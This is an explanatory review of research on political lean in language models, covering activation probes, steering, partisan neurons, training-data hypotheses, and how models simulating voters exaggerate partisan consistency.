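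In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and assistant versions along the same direction. Across the 84 unfinished sentences described earlier, the base model's scores covered a range of 1.75 and the assistant's a range of 0.40. Tam also pushed both models along narrower directions, including one associated with attacks on the Biden administration. The base model then produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant's descriptions of them remained neutral.

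Tam concludes that assistant training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. Both claims are less certain than this suggests. Tam fitted the probe only to the assistant version and concedes that the base model's scores may not have the same political meaning. Steering moved both models' scores by the same amount, but that follows from the arithmetic in the example above. The connection also cannot be completely cut, because pushing the assistant along the whole partisan direction changed its text.

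### Political neurons

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* looked for political stance in individual neurons (single units within a layer) rather than in a direction. The researchers fine-tuned four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six topics, including crime, race and the economy. For each topic, they made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model, ran the same text through both, and measured how much each neuron's activation differed.

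They kept the neurons with the largest differences, about 5% of the total. They classified neurons selected for all six topics as general political neurons (4.35% of all neurons) and the rest as topic-specific (0.65%).

To test the neurons' effect, the researchers copied activations from right-leaning versions of the models into the originals, which mostly leaned left, while the originals were generating answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right across topics, while copying those of topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning also reduced how much a political shift on one topic spread to others, by about 20%.

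This method finds the neurons that political fine-tuning changes, which may not be the ones that produced the original lean. Some of the general neurons may also respond to features that all the right-leaning training answers shared, such as tone. The test also could not record a neutral answer, because the prompt asked for a "leaning perspective" and the model judge had to choose left or right.

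### What a probe can mistake for politics

A probe may depend on famous names. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the test on Congress with three models, then asked them to spell each politician's name backwards instead of making a political statement. The best probes still predicted voting scores with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Much of the information therefore seems to come with the name, regardless of the task.

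The correlations were lower for members of the European Parliament, at 0.42 to 0.67. The same attention heads tended to be the most predictive for both legislatures, and Nourji found less overlap with the heads that worked best in the spelling task. This suggests that the models use some of the same components for American and European politics. But the two political prompts were worded almost identically, which could have produced some of the overlap.

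A probe's accuracy may also come from the wording of the text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reported in 2024 that its probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama 2's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these results with those of simple models given only the wording of the conversations. For education, the published probe scored 0.96 and the wording-only model scored 0.97. Llama 2 might still represent its user, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it does. Likewise, the wording of a tweet attacking Biden can reveal its author's party, so a probe that predicts the party doesn't show that the model has a deeper representation of politics.

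A better test would include the controls in *Represented but misread* (2026), which looked for information about a text's authorship. The paper compared its probes with classifiers that used only words, characters or features such as sentence length. It also kept related texts together, in either the training set or the test set. For political tweets, that would mean putting all of a politician's tweets in the same set.

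A political signal inside the model may not affect its answers. In Llama 2, some attention heads in the later layers predicted voting scores about as well as the best ones in the middle layers, but steering the later layers had almost no effect on slant. The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that most changes the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference between the average activations of the two groups of examples. Gurgurov and colleagues used such a difference, instead of a probe's weights, to steer models between liberal and conservative answers.

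All of these political experiments used open models, most with seven or eight billion parameters. Only OpenAI can read or alter ChatGPT's activations, so outsiders cannot run the same tests on it. ChatGPT could represent politics differently from the models tested.

### An internal test of the online-discourse hypothesis

*Persona Perspectives* links chatbots' activations to political writing. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative word models correlated with the differences between the activations for liberal and conservative personas in eight chatbots, at 0.64 on average. The chatbots therefore represent the two sides in a way that resembles partisan writing, but this does not explain which side a chatbot takes by default.

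A fuller test would need a model whose training documents and intermediate versions, called checkpoints, are public. Both are public for OLMo 3, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* has already measured the political balance of the data for most of the model's training stages. Checkpoints would show when a lean appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used them to track social stereotypes in a small OLMo 2 model. The overall bias score rose from 0.46 at the start of pretraining to 0.55 after 10,000 steps, then more slowly to 0.59 after 66,200.

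At each checkpoint, researchers would fit separate directions for ideology, type of writer and platform. Earlier work suggests this is feasible. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) identified a text's genre from activations, and *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) probed for 13 user attributes in models including OLMo 3. Ideology might need several directions, as in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), because a model could lean left on economics but not on immigration.

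The texts would have to include left-wing and right-wing examples of every kind of writing on the same subjects. Otherwise, a direction for newspaper writing would also partly represent left-wing politics, because the strictly filtered data for OLMo 2 contained almost no right-leaning text from established newspapers.

The researchers would then have to locate the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles and compared the activations with those of the models' default character. That character was close to roles such as reviewer and consultant and far from bards and ghosts. In one base model, the main dimensions separating the roles were nearly the same as in its assistant version, so researchers could look for the assistant's place before assistant training begins. On each political or stylistic direction, its position would be:

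position = (assistant − right-wing average) / (left-wing average − right-wing average)

A value of 0 would match typical right-wing text, and 1 would match typical left-wing text. If the right-wing texts averaged −2, the left-wing texts +2 and the assistant +1, the assistant's position would be 0.75. For the direction between casual and professional writing, 0 would match typical casual text and 1 typical professional text.

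The assistant's style could distort this figure. In *The Neutral Mask*, the assistant's average score was on the Republican side even though its text was balanced. Tam traced most of that score to a constant that came from the tweets, and part of the rest to a feature associated with formal, itemised writing. Comparing the assistant's political answers with its answers about cooking would remove some of this distortion.

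| Measurement | Would count for the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology at each checkpoint | A left lean appears during pretraining and is strongest on the issues where the corpus leans furthest left | The assistant's place stays central until assistant training |
| Type of writer and platform | The assistant sits near professional writing, and steering toward that writing moves its stances left | Steering changes the style but not the stances |
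| Links between issues | A cue on one issue moves activations on others that often appear with it in the corpus | Issues move independently, or together in ways unrelated to the corpus |

The second row tests only the educated-writer version of the hypothesis, so a negative result there would not rule out the other two. The test should also include questions about values, because a political lean that appears during pretraining could come from factual knowledge.

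Comparing models trained on different corpora would add little, because the political stances in the open corpora researchers have measured are nearly the same. Researchers could run a stronger test by training two copies of one model on corpora that differ only in the politics of their professional writing, then giving both copies the same assistant training. If both assistants ended up equally far to the left, the educated-writer explanation would be very hard to defend.

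## How models and people picture the political sides

Kozlowski and colleagues found that chatbots' internal representations of liberals and conservatives resemble the differences between liberal and conservative writing. But most voters' opinions fit the two sides much less neatly than partisan writing does. A model that learned politics from such writing might reproduce partisan arguments well and still represent the public inaccurately.

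### How loosely most people's opinions fit together

In the classic account, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), Converse used the word "constraint" for the links between a person's opinions. Constraint is stronger when one position better predicts the others. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension system, is probably a conservative, and so probably also opposes steeply progressive taxes and the nationalisation of private companies. "Conservative" marks a place on a line from left to right and is shorthand for a list of positions, but the label is a good guide only to the views of people who hold most of those positions.

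Converse argued that politicians and activists usually hold political views that fit together across issues, and that most voters don't. One can fairly safely predict that a legislator known for cutting taxes will oppose new welfare programmes. The same prediction fails for people who voted for that legislator because of the tax cuts. In American data from the time, supporters of more welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on lower taxes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites foundational studies in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views.

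Logic explains little about why certain political positions go together. The American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right in 1964, but eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left. In Converse's account, a very small number of people combine ideas into "packages", which everyone else then sees as belonging together naturally. Many people therefore learn "what goes with what" without learning why. Social pressure may also keep the packages together. An experiment by Coppock and Green (2022) suggests that people may be more likely to criticise politicians and activists than ordinary citizens for inconsistent positions.

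Later work qualifies this account. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, reports that the public's belief systems have changed dramatically since 2000 and that ideological thinking has risen. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, cite research that attributes part of the apparent instability in people's opinions to imprecise survey questions. Researchers still commonly assume a contrast between politically engaged people and everyone else.

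### Misjudging who belongs to each party

People also misjudge who supports each party. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked Americans what share of each party belonged to various groups. On average, people thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was 6%. They thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. According to Good Authority's *Democrats are gay, Republicans are rich*, they also overestimated how many Democrats were Black, atheists or union members, and how many Republicans were elderly, evangelical or Southern.

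The errors are larger for the opposing party, but people misjudge their own as well. Figures on the Dreier Roundtable website show that Republicans put the share of Democrats who are LGBT at 38%, while Democrats put it at 29%. Ahler and Sood's experiments suggest that people misperceive the parties and don't just struggle with percentages. Public Affairs Council's *How Our Political Parties See Each Other* quotes Ahler as saying that the people most interested in politics "hold the most skewed perceptions of party composition".

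It is easy to overestimate how common a trait is within a party when learning from contrasts between parties. Suppose 6% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans belonged to some group. Membership would be a useful clue to someone's party, even though 94% of Democrats would not be members. A language model learns to predict text partly from clues like this, so it could overweight them too.

### What a model would learn from engaged writers

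As the Twitter data showed, a small and unusually partisan group writes most political posts. This makes positions on different issues look more tightly linked online than they are among the public, even if everyone writes honestly.

Suppose the public is evenly split on each of two unrelated issues, and 90% of the most engaged tenth of the population take the same political side on both, compared with 60% of everyone else. The two positions then match for 63% of the public (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%). If the engaged tenth writes 90% of the posts, the positions match in 87% of them. For evenly split issues, the correlation is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, so it is 0.26 in the public and 0.74 in the posts.

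If a model learned its politics from such posts, its own answers should be about as consistent as an activist's. When it imitates a typical Democrat or Republican, it should also exaggerate how closely that person follows the party line, especially if it learned from what each side writes about the other.

### Are models as consistent as activists?

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tests the first prediction with 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. It scores each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then calculates the variance of each respondent's answers. With only two possible values, this comes to:

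variance = 1 − (share of conservative answers − share of liberal answers)²

Someone who always takes the same side scores 0, and someone who divides the answers evenly scores 1. The median voter scored about 0.79, which means taking the same side on 33 or 34 of the 46 questions. Strong partisans averaged 0.61. The language models averaged 0.60, which means taking the same side on 37 or 38 questions. The models therefore resemble strong partisans, but only about four answers separate either group from the median voter.

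These figures contradict the paper's introduction, which describes most models as close to the median voter. The result is less clear on a second measure, which is based on how precisely each set of answers can locate a respondent on a left-right scale. On that measure, the models cover roughly the same range as voters, and a few resemble the median voter.

The results for individual issues also complicate the comparison with activists. In the table below, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

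| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.18 |
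| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Scores below 0 are more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and scores above 1 are more conservative than the average strong Republican.

GPT-4o fits the prediction well, since it is at least as far left as strong Democrats on every issue. The other three are less like activists. Claude and Grok are to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and to the right of strong Republicans on gun control, a combination few activists would hold. GPT-5.4 matches the median voter on guns and police. The variance doesn't capture this because it depends only on how many answers fall on each side, not on which positions go together.

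Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. The first figure is less extreme than it sounds, because strong Democrats disagree among themselves, so a model that gives the liberal answer to every question on an issue will score to the left of their average. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models in the published table have the same score, −0.21.

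The consistency also disappears when the models vote on bills and Supreme Court cases. Their median variance was 0.66 on bills, compared with 0.19 for members of Congress, and 0.99 on cases, compared with 0.30 for justices. The comparison is loose because the human figures measure loyalty to a person's own side, while the models' figures measure switching between the two parties. The paper's explanation is that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, the models' consistency depends on recognising familiar political language, as the bundling version of the online-discourse hypothesis would predict. But the study's base models lacked this consistency.

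### Simulated partisans

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of survey respondents by putting a persona, a description of a person, in the prompt. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that such answers reproduced patterns in American survey data. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues warned that synthetic answers varied too little and changed with the wording and timing of the prompt, according to a summary of their work in *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026).

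Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether simulated partisans see one another as real ones do. In one survey, Americans had rated each party's supporters on traits such as morality and intelligence. The "hostility gap" is the difference between how a party's own supporters and its opponents rate it. The researchers also reported a standardised version:

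standardised gap = difference between the two groups' averages / spread of answers within the groups

The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Ratings of Democrats | Raw gap | Standardised gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Generative Agent, with GPT-4o | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |
| Short profile, with Mixtral | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Long life story, with Mixtral | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |

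In the Generative Agent method, a model writes expert reflections on a persona's life story, and GPT-4o then predicts the persona's answers. The method overstated the standardised gap by 64%, although its raw gap was smaller than the real one. This happened because the simulated partisans were too much alike, not because they were more hostile than real partisans. On a question about whether each party would subvert democracy, one of the raw gaps was also too large, at 0.50 versus 0.40 among people.

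Kang and colleagues' own method uses much longer life stories. A base model answers open-ended interview questions as one invented person, and a second model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones. The researchers match the resulting personas to real respondents by age, party and other characteristics. These personas usually came closer to the human answers than short profiles did. In a survey about how people think the other party sees them, the gap for Republicans was 1.18 among people, 4.50 for one model with short profiles, and 1.06 for the same model with life stories.

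Some of the difference in variety could come from assistant training rather than from the life stories. Kang and colleagues used the stories with base models, whereas the Generative Agent used GPT-4o, which has had assistant training.

### A population of ideologues

Bang and colleagues studied policy opinions rather than feelings about the parties. They used three models to simulate real respondents to three American surveys, giving the models each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulated public as in the real one. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. They compare the result to a population of ideologues.

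These two findings are closely related because a moderate exaggeration of party loyalty can make otherwise unrelated opinions look much more tightly linked. Suppose party is the only thing that connects two issues, and it correlates with each at 0.3. Party then explains 9% of the variation on each issue (0.3²), and the issues correlate with each other at 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). If a model doubles party's correlation with each issue to 0.6, both figures quadruple, to 36% and 0.36.

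OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme results. The Democrats and Republicans it simulated were 2.2 times as far apart as real ones, and opinions within each party varied only 41% as much. Unlike the other two models, it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

Telling a model to give more varied answers, or adding more randomness, weakened the correlations but made the simulated people unreliable. Real respondents changed sides on 8.1% of questions when asked again ten days later, while one model's personas changed sides on 15% to 18% under these methods. Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona fixed disagreements with its party, and gave more of them to personas of people who rarely follow politics. The two open models could then imitate loosely linked opinions much better, but they had not produced such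 disagreements on their own.

The pattern extends beyond American parties. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from respondents to a survey in 28 European countries and compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with the respondents' own. The persona explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the respondents'. People's answers to 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions, and the models' answers along about five.

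Some simulations exaggerate people's views, but in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), six models imitating 391 people in the United Kingdom chose neutral positions too often. The personas were based on demographic and personality data and had no party label, so the models may have had no partisan stereotype to apply.

A model can also produce exaggerated partisans from accurate information. Suppose 70% of Democrats support each of ten policies. A model that gives the most likely answer to every question will support all ten, while the average Democrat supports seven. Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern when models answered as personas based on real people. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the expected answer for someone with the persona's profile, compared with 0.44 for the real people's own answers. They correlated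 at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the particular person behind the persona. Excessive consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a caricature from online talk.

### The politics models attach to social groups

Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, tested which political views models associate with different groups. They gave eight models the Political Compass test, first without a persona and then with instructions to answer as, for example, a woman, a white person or a French speaker. Scores ran from −1 (left or libertarian) to +1 (right or authoritarian). The researchers called shifts in score from adding a persona explicit stereotypes, and shifts from giving the test in other languages implicit stereotypes.

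The largest explicit shift came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which moved 0.61 points to the economic right when answering as a white person. It had started at −0.81, so it was still left of centre. GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.19 points to the right when answering as an American, while the two Llama models barely changed for most personas.

Some of these shifts may have little to do with the group the model was asked to play. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved left on economics by 0.30 points when playing a man, 0.22 when playing a woman and 0.38 when playing a non-binary person. Because it moved in the same direction with all three personas, much of the change probably came from having any persona at all. The differences between the personas are smaller, at most 0.16 points, and are a better measure of the stereotype.

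The language of the test often had a larger effect than the persona. GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.26 points to the economic right when it answered as a Czech speaker and 0.49 points when it took the test in Czech. Löhr and colleagues interpret the shared direction as a sign that the model has a kind of awareness of its own biases, but translation and weaker command of a language can also move scores. The study shows that models associate groups with political positions. Because it did not compare the shifts with the opinions of real Czechs or white people, it does not show that models exaggerate these associations the way Ahler and Sood's respondents did.

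### Whether training on one subject changes others

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* reports that training models on right-leaning answers about one of six topics also moved their positions on the others, as expected if models learn political positions in bundles. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect spread most after training on crime (0.85) and least after training on gender (0.50), on a scale where stances run from −1 to +1.

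The researchers report a 20% reduction from freezing the general political neurons. This seems to refer to a drop of 0.21 points in the average spread, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a relative reduction of about a third.

The topics overlap, which could explain some of the spread. One of the training questions about crime asks whether the justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people, so training on crime also teaches a position on race. But overlap is a less convincing explanation for why economic views changed after training on race. The model may instead have learned to write as a conservative in general, which bundling would predict.

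Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested a much weaker cue. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name teams from the American South, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, and then asked both to rate their support on nine political subjects from 0 to 9.

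Both models changed, but in similar ways: their answers became more supportive of gun rights and also supported abortion. The original model almost always gave gay marriage 9 out of 9, while both trained versions occasionally gave it 1. When Terry asked for reasons, some replies defended such scores, but others were contradictory, corrected the score to another number or made no sense. One reply defended marriage equality as a human right after a score of 1.

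Terry suggests that the training may have just taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent. Training a third copy to name favourite colours would help test this. The two sets of teams may also have been too similar, because several Southern states are on the coast. The result is evidence against the idea that any regional cue brings a full set of political views with it. It is weaker evidence on whether views on different political issues come bundled together, because those issues appear together in political writing far more often than a football team and a view on abortion do.

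### Describing the public and imitating it

A model can describe public opinion well and still imitate people badly. Bang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues in which models described the range of opinion in a group better than they simulated it. They also cite Ma and Powell, who found that models predict fairly well which attitudes go together in the population. The models therefore have at least some of this information, and some of the exaggeration arises when they use it to answer as one person.

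Models may also picture political groups the way outsiders do. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Kang and colleagues, found that models given a demographic label tend to answer the way outsiders talk about that group rather than the way its members do. This resembles Ahler and Sood's finding that people misjudge the opposing party more than their own. Asking models what share of Democrats are union members, or what share of Republicans are rich, would allow a direct comparison with people's errors.

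Neither kind of copying accounts for a model's default answers. In the test with 46 policy questions, researchers told each model to pretend to be "a U.S. voter" without naming a party. A model that copied the typical voter's opinions should have scored near the median voter, but GPT-4o answered like a strong Democrat. It may picture the typical voter that way, but more likely the role made little difference, because models gave largely the same answers without that instruction. A model that has learned both sides' views can answer as either, so something else must determine which side it resembles when the prompt doesn't specify one.
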